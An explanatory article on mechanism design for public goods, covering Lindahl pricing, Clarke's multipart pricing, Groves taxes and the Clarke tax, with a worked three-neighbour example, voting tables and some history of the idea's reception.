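# Taxes and price schedules that make people reveal what public goods are worth to them

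## Why people misstate the value of a public good

A public good is one that everyone consumes in the same quantity and that nobody can stop others from using. Examples include national defence, street lighting and clean outdoor air. Private firms tend to supply too little of such goods, so governments buy them with taxes. To buy the right amount, a government has to know what the good is worth to the people who will use it, and only those people know. If their tax rises with the value they report, they gain by understating it, but if their tax does not depend on the report, those who want more of the good gain by exaggerating.

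From the 1970s on, economists devised taxes and price schedules meant to remove the gain from misreporting. The best known are Edward Clarke's multipart pricing, which bills each person a fixed charge and a variable one, the family of taxes named after Theodore Groves, and a scheme by Groves and John Ledyard in which citizens' messages determine both the amount of the good and everyone's tax. Simpler schemes that fail show what these have to overcome.

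### The efficient quantity

The modern theory starts with the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1954 defined a "collective consumption good" as one where each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*). A few years later, Richard Musgrave added the condition that nobody can be excluded from using the good. Few real goods fit this definition perfectly. Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, recounts how Stephen Enke objected in 1955 that highways, hospitals and libraries all get worse as more people use them. Samuelson conceded the point, calling his model a polar case and most government activity a blend of public and private. The schemes in this literature mostly assume the polar case, where one quantity serves everybody.

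Three neighbours, Ann, Ben and Cat, share a public good. When y units are already there, Ann would pay 10 − y per unit for a little more, Ben 8 − y and Cat 6 − y. These amounts are their marginal values. The good costs 12 per unit and can be bought in any fraction of a unit.

With a private good such as bread, a loaf is worth baking if some one person values it at more than its cost. A unit of a public good serves all three neighbours at once, so their values add up. The efficient quantity is the one at which everyone's marginal values together equal the marginal cost, a rule that economists call the Samuelson condition. Here it reads

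(10 − y) + (8 − y) + (6 − y) = 12,

which gives y = 4. At that quantity the marginal values are 6, 4 and 2. The four units are worth 32 to Ann, 24 to Ben and 16 to Cat, 72 in all, and they cost 48. The gain of 24 is the largest that any quantity can yield. At a fifth unit the three marginal values would come to only 9, which is less than the 12 it costs.

### Two governments that ask

Groves and Ledyard (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, describe two governments that collect this information in the most obvious ways. Their "naive" government sells the public good like a private good. Each person orders units and pays their full price, the government supplies the sum of the orders, and everybody enjoys the whole amount. Ann, who values the good most, would pay at most 10 for the first sliver, which costs 12, so she orders nothing, and neither do Ben and Cat. Output is zero, although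 the three together value that first sliver at 24.

A lower cost would not solve this problem. If a unit cost 9, Ann would buy exactly one, and Ben and Cat would buy none and use hers, although the efficient quantity would be 5. Each buyer compares the full cost of a unit with only their own share of its benefit. Groves and Ledyard point out that the outcome is the same if people make voluntary donations instead of placing orders.

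The second government borrows from Erik Lindahl, a Swedish economist who in 1919 worked out how taxpayers might share the cost of public goods according to the benefit they get. *Just Taxation*, the English translation (Lindahl 1958), begins with the problem of what price each of two groups, one well-to-do and one relatively poor, should pay for its part in public consumption. Lindahl proposed charging each person a price equal to their own marginal value, so that everyone wants the same quantity. In the example, these Lindahl prices are 6, 4 and 2 per unit. At those prices Ann, Ben and Cat each want four units, and they pay 24, 16 and 8, which covers the cost of 48. Each person's benefit exceeds their tax by 8.

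The problem is that Groves and Ledyard's "Lindahl" government has to base prices on what people report. Each person reports their marginal value at every quantity. The government supplies the quantity at which these values add up to the cost of a unit, and charges each person, for every unit, the marginal value they reported at that quantity. Each person's report therefore sets their own price.

Suppose each person may shift the reported schedule up or down by a constant. Ann reports 10 − a − y, Ben 8 − b − y and Cat 6 − c − y, where a positive a, b or c is an understatement. The government looks for the quantity at which the reports sum to 12:

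24 − (a + b + c) − 3y = 12, so y = 4 − (a + b + c)/3.

Every 1 that Ann takes off her schedule thus costs a third of a unit of output. The y units are worth 10y − y²/2 to her, and she pays a price of 10 − a − y on each of them. Her net gain is

10y − y²/2 − (10 − a − y)y = ay + y²/2.

If Ann raises a slightly, her net gain rises at the rate y through the first term and falls at the rate (a + y)/3 because output shrinks. She stops when the two rates are equal, so y = (a + y)/3, or a = 2y. Ben and Cat face the same calculation, so b = c = 2y as well. The three understatements total 6y, and substituting this into the formula for output gives y = 4 − 2y. Output is therefore 4/3, and each person has lowered the reported schedule by 8/3.

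Nobody ends up with a lower price. Ann's reported value at the new quantity is 10 − 8/3 − 4/3 = 6, which is what she would have paid had everyone been honest, and Ben and Cat again pay 4 and 2. The three understatements cancel out in the prices but cut the quantity to a third of what it should be, so each person's gain drops from 8 to about 4.4.

Yet any one of them could gain by understating the good's value. If Ben and Cat tell the truth, Ann does best to report a schedule 4.8 below her true one. Output falls to 2.4, but her price falls from 6 to 2.8, and her gain rises from 8 to 14.4. Ben and Cat pay higher prices and get less of the good.

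Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, traced the same result in a diagram for two people and identified its cause. Clarke defines a person's derived supply price as the marginal cost minus what everyone else reports. When all three neighbours have lowered their schedules by 8/3, Ben and Cat together report 26/3 − 2y, which leaves Ann with a derived supply price of 10/3 + 2y. She pays that price on all the units, so asking for a little more of the good also makes the earlier units more expensive, and her total bill grows at the rate 10/3 + 4y. At y = 4/3 that rate is 26/3, which is her true marginal value, while the price she reports and pays is only 6. In Clarke's terms, people treat the derived price as an average price when they should face it as a marginal one. His remedy is a two-part bill. It combines a fixed charge, which is based on a price assigned to each person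 beforehand and does not depend on that person's own report, with a variable charge that follows the derived price unit by unit, so that people face it as a marginal price.

Clarke also considered a more cunning player. If Ann knows that Ben and Cat will adjust their reports to hers, each ending with an understatement of 2y, she can do better than 8/3 by lowering her schedule by about 5.5. Output drops below one unit, her gain rises to about 5.5, and the others' gains fall by half. Clarke concluded that the outcome is indeterminate if everybody tries this.

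| Lindahl's scheme when | Quantity | Prices (Ann, Ben, Cat) | Net gains (Ann, Ben, Cat) | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everyone is truthful | 4 | 6, 4, 2 | 8, 8, 8 | 24 |
| only Ann understates | 2.4 | 2.8, 5.6, 3.6 | 14.4, 2.9, 2.9 | 20.2 |
| all three understate | 1.33 | 6, 4, 2 | 4.4, 4.4, 4.4 | 13.3 |
| Ann understates and foresees the others' replies | 0.92 | 3.5, 5.2, 3.2 | 5.5, 2.1, 2.1 | 9.8 |

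The figure of 8/3 depends on the straight-line schedules and on the rule that people may only shift them. But Groves and Ledyard show that in a much more general economy, people under the Lindahl government still report less than their true marginal values and get too little of the good. The shortfall grows with the number of people. If n people have schedules with the same slope, the algebra above gives 1/n of the efficient quantity, so ten neighbours would get a tenth of it.

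### Samuelson's argument, and a doubt about it

Samuelson had foreseen this in the 1954 article. "No decentralized pricing system", he wrote, could find the right level of collective consumption, because "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Paul Samuelson* (2017) reproduces the passage. In an ordinary market, a shopper who pretends not to care for bread goes without it, and one shopper among thousands cannot change its price. But people who hide their interest in a public good still get whatever the others pay for. And because a Lindahl price is personal, Ann is the only buyer at her price, so she can influence it however many taxpayers there are.

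Samuelson thought an all-knowing planner could calculate the optimum. Hammond quotes him as saying that the solution "exists" and that the problem is "how to 'find' it". He considered training citizens to behave like a "parametric decentralized bureaucrat", someone who reports honestly by rule, but saw no reason why they would keep to the rule. A year later he reached the same conclusion about voting.

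Leif Johansen doubted that people misstate their values this readily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his 1977 argument that there is little evidence of systematic misstatement in elections and that societies produce far more public goods than the free-rider theory predicts. Laboratory experiments give him some support. In a typical experiment, ten people receive €10 each and may put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everyone gives everything, each leaves with €20, but someone who gives nothing while the other nine give everything leaves with €28. A purely selfish player gives nothing. Real groups usually contribute between 40% and 60% of the optimum, and contributions shrink as the game goes on, though never to zero.

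The output of 4/3 in the example is best taken as what calculating people would produce, and real neighbours might produce more. That gives a tax authority little reassurance, because the falling contributions suggest that people learn what is in their interest, and elections are weak evidence about taxes, since a voter's own tax bill hardly ever depends on what that voter says.

### What it means for truth to pay

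Economists call a scheme incentive-compatible if truthful reporting is optimal for each participant. But which report is optimal may depend on what other people do, as it does under the Lindahl government. If Ben and Cat have lowered their schedules by a total of T, then combining a = 2y with the formula for output gives Ann a best understatement of (24 − 2T)/5. This is 4.8 if the others are honest, and 8/3 if each of them has lowered their schedule by 8/3.

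In the strictest sense, a scheme makes people tell the truth if truth is a dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a person whatever the others do. Ann does best to report her own values, and she can do so without knowing anything about Ben and Cat or even assuming that they are sensible. Clarke and Groves wanted schemes of this kind.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each is best given the others' actual choices. The three understatements of 8/3 form a Nash equilibrium. Honesty is best in this weaker sense if honest reports form such an equilibrium, so that Ann does best to be honest when Ben and Cat are. Groves and Ledyard rely on Nash equilibrium for their own scheme, in which consumers take everyone else's messages as given, much as shoppers take prices as given. A message in their scheme need not be a whole schedule, so it counts as truthful if it gives the person's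 true marginal value at the quantity that the government supplies. Relying on equilibrium leaves open how people who cannot see each other's values would reach it in practice.

In the third meaning, called Bayesian, Ann does not know Ben's and Cat's values but has beliefs about how likely various values are. Reporting her true value is best for her on average, given those beliefs and provided the others are truthful too. The designer also has to know what people believe.

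A scheme that makes truth a dominant strategy also passes the two weaker tests, but a scheme can pass those without making truth a dominant strategy. The Lindahl government fails all three. Ann does best by reporting her true value only if Ben and Cat understate theirs by a total of 12, in which case the government supplies nothing. If she is unsure of their values, her best understatement is twice the quantity she expects the government to supply, which is still above zero.

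### What else a scheme has to get right

Many results about truthful reporting hold only under the assumption of no income effects, meaning that a person's value for the public good does not depend on how much money they have left. In the example, Ann's schedule is 10 − y whether her tax is 8 or 24. Groves and Ledyard note that, for the taxes Groves studied, this assumption makes a person's true schedule the best report regardless of what the others send. The assumption is reasonable for a row of street lamps but much less so for a defence budget, where the tax is large enough to change what people feel they can afford.

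Budget balance means that taxes add up to exactly the cost of the public good. A shortfall leaves the good unpaid for, and a surplus is money citizens lose unless somebody can return it without changing their incentives. The Lindahl government balances its budget for any set of reports, true or false, because it picks the quantity at which the reported values sum to 12 and charges those values.

Voluntary participation requires that nobody end up worse off than with no public good and no tax. Lindahl's scheme meets this standard too, even after everyone has understated, since each of the three neighbours still gains about 4.4. A stricter version requires that nobody do better by staying out while the others carry on. Lindahl's scheme fails this one because people who stay out can still use the public good. If Cat withdrew and Ann and Ben ran the scheme honestly without her, they would supply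 3 units, which Cat would enjoy without paying. She would gain 13.5, compared with 8 from joining. Ann and Ben would each do better outside as well, as long as the other two stayed in. The milder standard is the usual one because governments can compel people to pay.

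## Clarke's assigned price schedules

Under the Lindahl government, Ann's report affects both how much of the good the neighbours get and the price she pays for it. In Clarke's scheme, the government gives each person an assigned price for each unit before anyone reports, so Ann's report cannot change hers. The assigned prices can be arbitrary, as long as they add up to the marginal cost. Clarke let them vary from one unit to the next, but constant prices are enough here. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cat each have an assigned price of 4.

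### How the government works out the bills

This government differs from the Lindahl government only in how it bills people. It collects reports and chooses the quantity in the same way, so honest reports again lead to four units.

To work out Ann's bill, the government needs her derived supply price:

12 − (8 − y) − (6 − y) = 2y − 2.

This price is the part of the cost that Ben's and Cat's values do not cover. It is 4 at three units and 6 at four. It is negative for most of the first unit, because Ben and Cat together value that unit at more than its cost. Ben's derived price is 2y − 4 and Cat's is 2y − 6. At four units the three derived prices are 6, 4 and 2, which equal the neighbours' marginal values. If each neighbour could choose any quantity along their own derived price schedule, all three would choose four units.

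Ann's bill consists of a fixed charge and a variable charge. For the fixed charge, the government first finds out how much it would supply if Ann sent no report. Clarke's rule is to treat a silent person as someone who values every unit at exactly their assigned price, and to do the same for any range of quantities that a person leaves blank. Without Ann's report the government would therefore look for the quantity at which

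4 + (8 − y) + (6 − y) = 12,

which is three units. Clarke calls this her assigned output. It is also the quantity at which her derived price equals her assigned price. Her fixed charge is 4 for each of these three units, or 12. If all three neighbours stayed silent, their assumed values would add up to 12 at every quantity and the rule would not settle on any output, so somebody has to report.

When Ann reports, output rises from three units to four. She pays a variable charge for this increase, at her derived price for each bit of the fourth unit. That price rises steadily from 4 to 6, so the unit costs her 5. Her total tax is 17.

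Without Cat's report, the government would supply five units, so her fixed charge is 4 × 5 = 20. Her report lowers output to four, so her variable charge is negative. Her derived price is 4 at five units and 2 at four, which gives her a refund of 3 and a tax of 17. Ben's assigned output is four, the same as the actual output, so he pays only his fixed charge of 16.

| | Ann | Ben | Cat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
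| Assigned price | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Derived price at y units | 2y − 2 | 2y − 4 | 2y − 6 | |
| Assigned output | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| Fixed charge | 12 | 16 | 20 | 48 |
| Variable charge | 5 | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| Tax | 17 | 16 | 17 | 50 |
| Value of four units | 32 | 24 | 16 | 72 |
| Net gain | 15 | 8 | −1 | 22 |

The taxes add up to 50, although the good costs only 48. Clarke notes that the taxes can never fall short of the cost, and that they match it only if everyone's assigned price equals their derived price at the actual output. He calculated that the excess is tiny even in groups of moderate size. Cat pays 17 for a good worth 16 to her, which is a bigger problem for her than the excess.

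### Why honesty pays

If Ann understates her values by 3 at every quantity while Ben and Cat are honest, output falls from four units to three and her tax falls from 17 to 12. She saves 5 in tax but loses the fourth unit, which was worth 6.5 to her. If she overstates by 3 instead, output rises to five units. The fifth unit is worth 5.5 to her but adds 7 to her tax. Either way she is 1.5 worse off than if she had been honest. In general, shifting her schedule up or down by an amount a makes her a²/6 worse off. Understating by 4.8, which gained her 6.4 under the Lindahl government, now leaves her 3.84 worse off.

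Ann faces the same derived price schedule in both schemes, but now as a marginal price instead of an average one. She pays for each bit of output at the derived price for that bit. At four units, giving up a little output saves her 6 per unit, which is what that output is worth to her. Under the Lindahl government it would save her 14 per unit, because her other units would get cheaper too.

Clarke also explains this in terms of scarcity rent, the amount a person pays above the sum of the derived prices for each unit. For Ann's four units, the derived prices add up to 8. Her Lindahl bill of 24 therefore includes a rent of 16, which she can reduce by asking for less. Her bill of 17 in Clarke's scheme includes a rent of 9, which she cannot reduce because it depends only on her assigned price and on what Ben and Cat report.

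Ann does not need to know what the others will report. If Ben and Cat are honest, her best choice is four units, where her derived price and her marginal value are both 6. If they together understate by 6, her derived price becomes 2y + 4, and her best choice is two units, where both are 8. Their reports change her best point, but it always lies on her true schedule, so she can reach it by reporting that schedule. Clarke's argument assumes no income effects.

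Clarke's scheme works because a person's report affects her tax only by changing the quantity. Ann, for example, reports that four units are worth 32 to her and pays 17. Summaries of the scheme sometimes lose this feature. After Clarke died in 2013, a Cato Institute obituary and *Remembering Ed Clarke*, a colleague's tribute (Mannix 2013), both used the example of a bridge to explain the yes-or-no version of his idea. In both accounts, people whose bids decide the matter pay the full amount they bid. Such a person would do better with a slightly lower bid that still got the bridge built.

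### Misleading the others

Under the Lindahl government, Ann could do even better if she foresaw how Ben and Cat would respond to her report. Clarke therefore tested his own scheme against such a player, a "leader" who knows how the "follower" will behave and tries to exploit that knowledge.

Ann's report changes the derived prices that Ben and Cat face, but this helps her only if they change their own reports in response. Ben's best response to any derived price schedule is a point on his true schedule. If he has reported that whole schedule, he has no reason to change it when Ann's report shifts his prices, and the same is true of Cat. Ann therefore cannot get them to report anything that makes her better off. She can still change what they pay, which is why groups may gain by coordinating their reports.

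The argument requires followers to report in a way that does not depend on the leader. Clarke discusses this in a footnote, which a numerical example can illustrate. Suppose that Ben and Cat wait to see what Ann reports, then send only the value that applies at the resulting output and leave the rest of their schedules blank. The government fills in the blanks with their assigned prices of 4, so Ann's derived price is 12 − 4 − 4 = 4 at practically every quantity. She would like six units at that price, so she insists on six, whatever the price. She pays 24 and her gain rises from 15 to 18, while Ben's gain falls from 8 to 6 and Cat's loss grows from 1 to 6. Ben and Cat report true values, but Ann's choice of output determines which values they report. Reporting a full schedule protects them, and a government could rule out the problem by collecting sealed reports and opening them together.

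### A slow reception

Few economists noticed the idea at first. Nicolaus Tideman, a graduate student at the University of Chicago with Clarke, describes the early reaction in *Tullock, Tideman, and the Origins of the Demand-Revealing Process* (2013), a chapter in Lee's (2013) *Public Choice, Past and Present*. In the spring of 1968, Clarke stopped him in a hallway and said he had found a way to get people to report their preferences for public goods truthfully. Tideman had absorbed Samuelson's argument that they never would, and assumed Clarke was deluding himself. Clarke later sent the paper to Gordon Tullock, the editor of the journal *Public Choice*. Tullock could not understand it, but published it in 1971 because it would be important if it was right.

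In 1975 the economist Martin Bailey told Tideman that Clarke was right. Tideman went back to the article, worked it out in about ten minutes and ran to Tullock's office. They decided to write a version that other people could follow. Tideman also wrote to Samuelson and asked whether he now thought his 1954 statement was wrong. Samuelson replied that it needed no revision, because he had never said that honest reporting was impossible to achieve.

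Accounts of Clarke's doctorate differ. According to the Cato Institute's obituary, his adviser was George Stigler, who rejected the dissertation, and Chicago awarded the degree only in 1978, after other economists had taken up the idea. Tideman recalls that Tullock telephoned Stigler to warn him that Clarke might one day win a Nobel Prize for work that Chicago had not thought worth a doctorate. But George Tolley, whom Tideman identifies as the actual supervisor, remembered no stalemate. He recalled that Clarke kept revising until his draft was good enough. By the time he received the degree, Clarke had gone into government. He spent most of his career at the US Office of Management and Budget. Mannix writes that from 1981 he was the first person in its regulatory office to handle the Environmental Protection Agency's rules.

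### The bill as a triangle

Tideman's discovery led to Tideman and Tullock (1976), *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*. It attributes the neglect of Clarke's work partly to how counterintuitive the idea is and partly to his "difficult writing style". Its diagram uses the same curves as Clarke's but divides the bill differently.

Tideman and Tullock call the derived price schedule a "synthetic supply schedule". They interpret it as the cost to society of supplying one person with more of the good, minus what the extra output is worth to everyone else. Sending no report is much like abstaining in a vote, and amounts to offering to pay one's assigned share of whatever quantity the others want. A person who does report pays the assigned price on all of the actual output, plus the area of the triangle between the assigned price and the synthetic supply schedule, from the quantity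 the others would have chosen to the quantity actually supplied.

Ann's assigned price of 4 per unit comes to 16 for four units. Her triangle is one unit wide, from three units to four, and 2 high, because her derived price at four units is 6. Its area is 1, so she pays 17, as before. Cat's triangle runs from five units to four and also has an area of 1, and Ben has no triangle. The areas of the triangles add up to the total excess of 2.

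Each triangle in the diagram is the charge for the loss a person's report causes the others. Ben and Cat have to pay 8 between them for the fourth unit, which is worth only 7 to them, so Ann's report makes them worse off by 1 and she pays that amount. Cat's report deprives Ann and Ben of a fifth unit that is worth 9 to them and would have cost them 8, so she also pays 1. The government does not give this money to the people who lost out, because anyone who expected compensation would have a reason to exaggerate the loss. Tideman and Tullock named this charge the Clarke tax. Tideman and Plassmann (2016) see the same principle in several later schemes, that people must bear the marginal cost of their actions if a process is to be efficient.

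The diagram also shows how much a person gains by reporting. Ann gains 1.5, because she gets 15 if she reports and 13.5 if she stays silent. Cat also gains 1.5. If she stayed silent, she would get five units, pay a tax of 20 and lose 2.5. She loses under this scheme whatever she does, but reporting honestly reduces her loss to 1.

### Who sets the assigned prices

Clarke suggested that a court might assign the prices, but he did not say what the court should base them on. Whatever the prices are, each neighbour still does best by being honest, and the neighbours get four units. The prices do, however, greatly affect who gains.

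| Assigned prices (Ann, Ben, Cat) | Taxes | Net gains | Excess over cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 12, 16, 28 | 20, 8, −12 | 8 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 17, 16, 17 | 15, 8, −1 | 2 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 20.25, 16, 12.25 | 11.75, 8, 3.75 | 0.5 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 24, 16, 8 | 8, 8, 8 | 0 |

If the court happened to assign exactly the Lindahl prices, shown in the last row, all the triangles would vanish, and everyone would pay the Lindahl tax with no reason to lie. The excess grows with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the excess to a quarter. Cat needs an assigned price below about 3.8 to be better off.

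Tideman and Tullock proposed to get closer to the Lindahl prices by paying someone to set the shares and deducting some multiple of the sum of the triangles from that person's pay. The tax-setter would then want to guess each person's marginal value as accurately as possible. They thought the best way to fill the post was to invite bids for it, with precautions against bribery. They also thought advanced statistical methods might produce good estimates.

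The tax-setter must not base a person's assigned price on her reports in earlier decisions. If Ann knew that a low report this year would lower her assigned price next year, she would have a reason to understate what the good is worth to her, which is the problem the scheme was meant to solve. The setter would have to rely on things like income instead, and people with unusual tastes would still get the wrong prices. Cat, for example, might dislike the good more than other people with her income do.

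The proposal is attractive because a tax-setter's mistakes do little harm. A Lindahl government that bases its prices on false reports provides the wrong quantity, whereas a tax-setter who guesses badly still gets the quantity right. The bad guess only creates some excess revenue and divides the gains unfairly, though for someone in Cat's position the unfair division is the whole problem.

The neighbours could also renegotiate their prices. Cat could pay Ann 8 to exchange the equal prices for the Lindahl ones. Ann would then gain 16 instead of 15, and Cat would break even instead of losing 1. Clarke did not mind such deals, because they only move money around. People still have no reason to misreport after bargaining over their assigned prices, so output stays efficient. He accepted that people who were unsure of each other's values would not get rid of all the excess. Bargaining helps Cat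 only a little, because it starts from the court's decision. Ann will not give up her low price for less than it is worth to her, so Cat ends up paying nearly as much as before.

Tideman and Tullock acknowledged the danger in a starker case, in which a town wants to tear down somebody's house to make room for a park. If the others value the park more than the occupant values the house, the occupant loses the house. Tideman and Tullock pointed out that majority rule has the same flaw, and suggested constitutional limits on what people may propose, such as a rule that the town must pay reasonable compensation for property it takes.

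By 2013 Tideman was more critical. When the government sets the level of spending, it counts a group's benefits in full even if the group pays too little for them, and the group's share of the cost does not change. Tideman now wanted decisions that leave nearly everyone better off, and he doubted that Clarke's process would produce them. He put more hope in decentralisation, in which people move to places whose taxes and spending they like.

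Fryxell, in *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem*, objects that Clarke's scheme can make people pay even when the government supplies nothing. This would happen to the three neighbours if the good cost 24 per unit and each had an assigned price of 8. The efficient quantity would then be zero. But if Cat sent no report, the government would treat her as willing to pay 8 and supply one unit, so her fixed charge is 8. Her honest report reduces output to zero and earns her a refund of 7, so she pays 1. Ann and Ben pay nothing.

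## The general Groves tax

Clarke designed his scheme for a good that a government can buy in any quantity. But many public decisions are choices among separate options, such as whether to build a bridge or which of three sites to use for a school. Groves taxes, named after Theodore Groves, work for any list of options, and Clarke's bill is a special case.

### The rule

Suppose the government has settled beforehand what share of each option's cost each person would pay. A person's net value for an option is what the option is worth to them minus their share of its cost. The government asks everyone for their net value of every option and chooses the option with the highest total. It then taxes each person:

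their cost share − the others' reported net value of the chosen option + a free term.

The government may set each person's free term at any level and may base it on other people's reports, but the person's own report must not affect it.

In the three-person example, each neighbour's share is again 4 per unit. Four units have a net value of 16 to Ann, 8 to Ben and 0 to Cat, 24 in all. With a free term of zero, Ann pays her cost share of 16 minus the net value of 8 to Ben and Cat, which comes to 8. By the same rule, Ben pays nothing and Cat receives 8. Each neighbour gains 24, the gain of the whole group. The taxes add up to zero, so the government has to find the 48 for the good elsewhere.

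### Why truth is a dominant strategy

The proof takes a few lines. Let v(x) be what option x is really worth to Ann, c(x) her share of its cost, r(x) the net value she reports and S(x) the total net value that everyone else reports. The government chooses the x that makes r(x) + S(x) as large as possible. With a free term of h, Ann's tax is c(x) − S(x) + h, so her gain is

v(x) − c(x) + S(x) − h.

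She cannot change S or h. She can only influence which option the government chooses, and she wants it to choose the one with the highest v(x) − c(x) + S(x). If she reports her true net values, r(x) equals v(x) − c(x), and the government chooses that option.

This argument holds even if Ben and Cat lie. The government may then pick an option that is bad for the group, but Ann still cannot do better than to report the truth. The proof assumes there are no income effects, because it subtracts the tax from a value that does not depend on the size of the tax.

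### The Clarke tax as one choice of the free term

Clarke's version sets Ann's free term at the highest total net value the others could reach if she had no say. Ben and Cat together put a net value of 6y − y² on y units, which is largest at three units, where it is 9. Adding 9 to the tax of 8 gives Ann's bill of 17 in Clarke's scheme.

| | Ann | Ben | Cat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost share of four units | 16 | 16 | 16 | 48 |
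| Others' net value of four units | 8 | 16 | 24 | |
| Tax if the free term is zero | 8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Clarke's free term | 9 | 16 | 25 | 50 |
| Total bill | 17 | 16 | 17 | 50 |
| of which Clarke tax | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A person's Clarke tax is the highest total value the others could get from any option, minus the total they get from the option the government chooses. The tax is never negative, and it is zero for anyone whose report doesn't change the outcome. Leaving a person out of the calculation is the same as assigning them a net value of zero for every option, which matches Clarke's rule that a person who reports nothing is assumed to value each unit at their assigned price.

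In Clarke's version, cost shares affect Ann's bill only through the free term. Her tax adds her own share and subtracts the others' net values, which are already reduced by their shares, so it includes the whole cost of 48 however that cost is divided. Subtracting the 24 and 16 that four units are worth to Ben and Cat leaves 8 before the free term, which is also the sum of Ann's derived supply prices for the four units.

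Under Clarke's choice, each person also gains what they add to the group's total. Ann's gain of 15 is the group's 24 minus the 9 that the others could have reached without her. Cat's gain is 24 − 25, or −1, because the other two would have done slightly better if she had paid her share without reporting a value.

### Two votes

Tideman and Tullock introduce the Clarke tax with a vote between two policies, A and B. Each of three voters names the policy they prefer and the most they would pay, in dollars, to have it instead of the other.

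| Voter | A | B | Clarke tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 60 | 50 |

Policy A wins by 70 to 60. Without voter 1, B would win by 60 to 40, so voter 1 pays the difference, 20. Without voter 3, B would win by 60 to 30, so voter 3 pays 30. Voter 2 does not change the result, so voter 2 pays nothing.

Voter 1 would pay 20 whether they reported 21 or 1,000. If they reported less than 20, B would win, and they would miss getting a policy worth 30 to them for 20. Voter 2 could win only by claiming more than 70, and would then pay 70 for a policy worth 60 to them. If the totals are equal, the government tosses a coin.

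With options like these, a voter never does worse by telling the truth than by lying, but often does no better. Voter 2 gets the same outcome and pays the same tax with any claim below 70. A voter who is unsure of the others' reports still has a reason to be honest, because any misstatement might change the outcome and leave the voter worse off. In the three-person example, where the quantity can change by tiny amounts, any shift in Ann's schedule leaves her worse off.

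Unlike majority rule, this method takes account of how strongly people feel. If B were worth 80 to voter 2, it would win even though two voters opposed it, and voter 2 would pay 70. Tideman and Tullock cite Howard Bowen's 1943 result that majority rule is efficient when the intensity of voters' preferences is symmetrically distributed, a condition the Clarke tax does not need.

Their other table adds a policy C and keeps every voter's difference between A and B as it was.

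| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total | Total without voter 1 | Total without voter 2 | Total without voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 50 | 0 | 40 | 90 | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| Policy B | 20 | 60 | 0 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Policy C | 0 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Clarke tax | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 | | | |
| Gain from voting | 20 | 0 | 10 | 30 | | | |

Majority voting can't settle on a policy here, because voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Adding up the amounts avoids this cycle, because totals of 90, 80 and 70 can be ranked in only one order. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no method based only on voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Tideman and Tullock point out that this theorem doesn't apply to their method, because it uses more information than rankings.

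Voter 1 now pays 30, because without voter 1, C would win with 70 and A would have 40. If voter 1 claimed that A was worth 25 to lower the tax, the total for A would fall to 65 and B would win with 80. The tax would drop from 30 to 10, but voter 1 would get a policy worth 20 instead of one worth 50. Voter 3 pays 80 − 50 = 30, because without voter 3, B would win with 80 and A would have 50.

These totals rank the policies without a cycle only because each voter puts all three on one scale, which rules out income effects. Tideman and Tullock describe a voter who would pay 22 to have B instead of C and 32 to have A instead of B, but only 50, not 54, to have A instead of C. Someone who has already paid 22 is poorer and will pay less for the next step. If the government asked about each pair separately, a second voter with the opposite tastes who offered 21, 31 and 51 on the same pairs would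 bring the cycle back. A would beat B by 1, B would beat C by 1 and C would beat A by 1. Tideman and Tullock would rather have each voter privately approximate these values on a single scale and submit that.

### A menu of prices

The other two voters' reports set the price of each policy for voter 1, regardless of what voter 1 reports. C is free because the other two would choose it. B would leave them 10 worse off than C, so it costs voter 1 10, and A costs 30. Voter 1 in effect picks from this menu. The table shows each policy's value to each voter, minus its price on that voter's own menu.

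| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 − 30 = 20 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 60 − 70 = −10 | 20 − 40 = −20 |
| 3 | 40 − 30 = 10 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 50 − 60 = −10 |

The three voters have different favourites, yet at these prices each of them does best with A. Voters always agree in this way because a policy's value to one voter, minus its price, equals its total value to everyone minus a constant, so every voter ranks the policies by total value. Clarke's neighbours agree on four units for the same reason. On her menu, Ann can have three units for a tax of 12, four for 17 or five for 24, which would leave her with gains of 13.5, 15 and 13.5.

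A false report cannot lower any price on the menu, so it can only make the government pick the wrong item. The free term adds the same amount to every price, so it changes how well off a person is but not which option is best for them. Mackenzie and Trudeau (2026), in *Endogenous shareholding auctions*, call the set of outcomes a person can reach by varying their own report the "option set".

Tideman and Tullock describe each voter's position as an "entitlement to the consequence of one's abstention". A voter pays no Clarke tax for the outcome the others would choose without him, but must pay for any other outcome. They see a similarity to majority rule, where a voter is entitled only to what a majority of the others want, unless the others are evenly split.

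### Why only Groves taxes will do

A government that wants to choose the efficient option every time and make truth a dominant strategy must use the Groves formula. It can set the free term in endless ways, but it has no other freedom. The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved this for people who might have any values at all in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (1977). Bengt Holmström extended the result in 1979 to many cases in which the possible values are more limited. Both results assume no income effects.

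The proof starts from the fact that, in any scheme where truth is a dominant strategy, a person's tax can depend on their own report only through the option the government chooses. If two reports led to the same option but different taxes, someone whose honest report carried the higher tax would send the other one.

In the two-policy vote, the voters other than voter 1 favour B by 20, so an efficient government must choose A if voter 1 values it at more than 20 and B if voter 1 values it at less. Let d be how much higher voter 1's tax is when A wins. A voter who values A at 21 must want A to win, so d cannot exceed 21. A voter who values it at 19 must want B to win, so d cannot be less than 19. Repeating this with values ever closer to 20, such as 20.01 and 19.99, shows that d must be exactly 20, which is the Groves tax.

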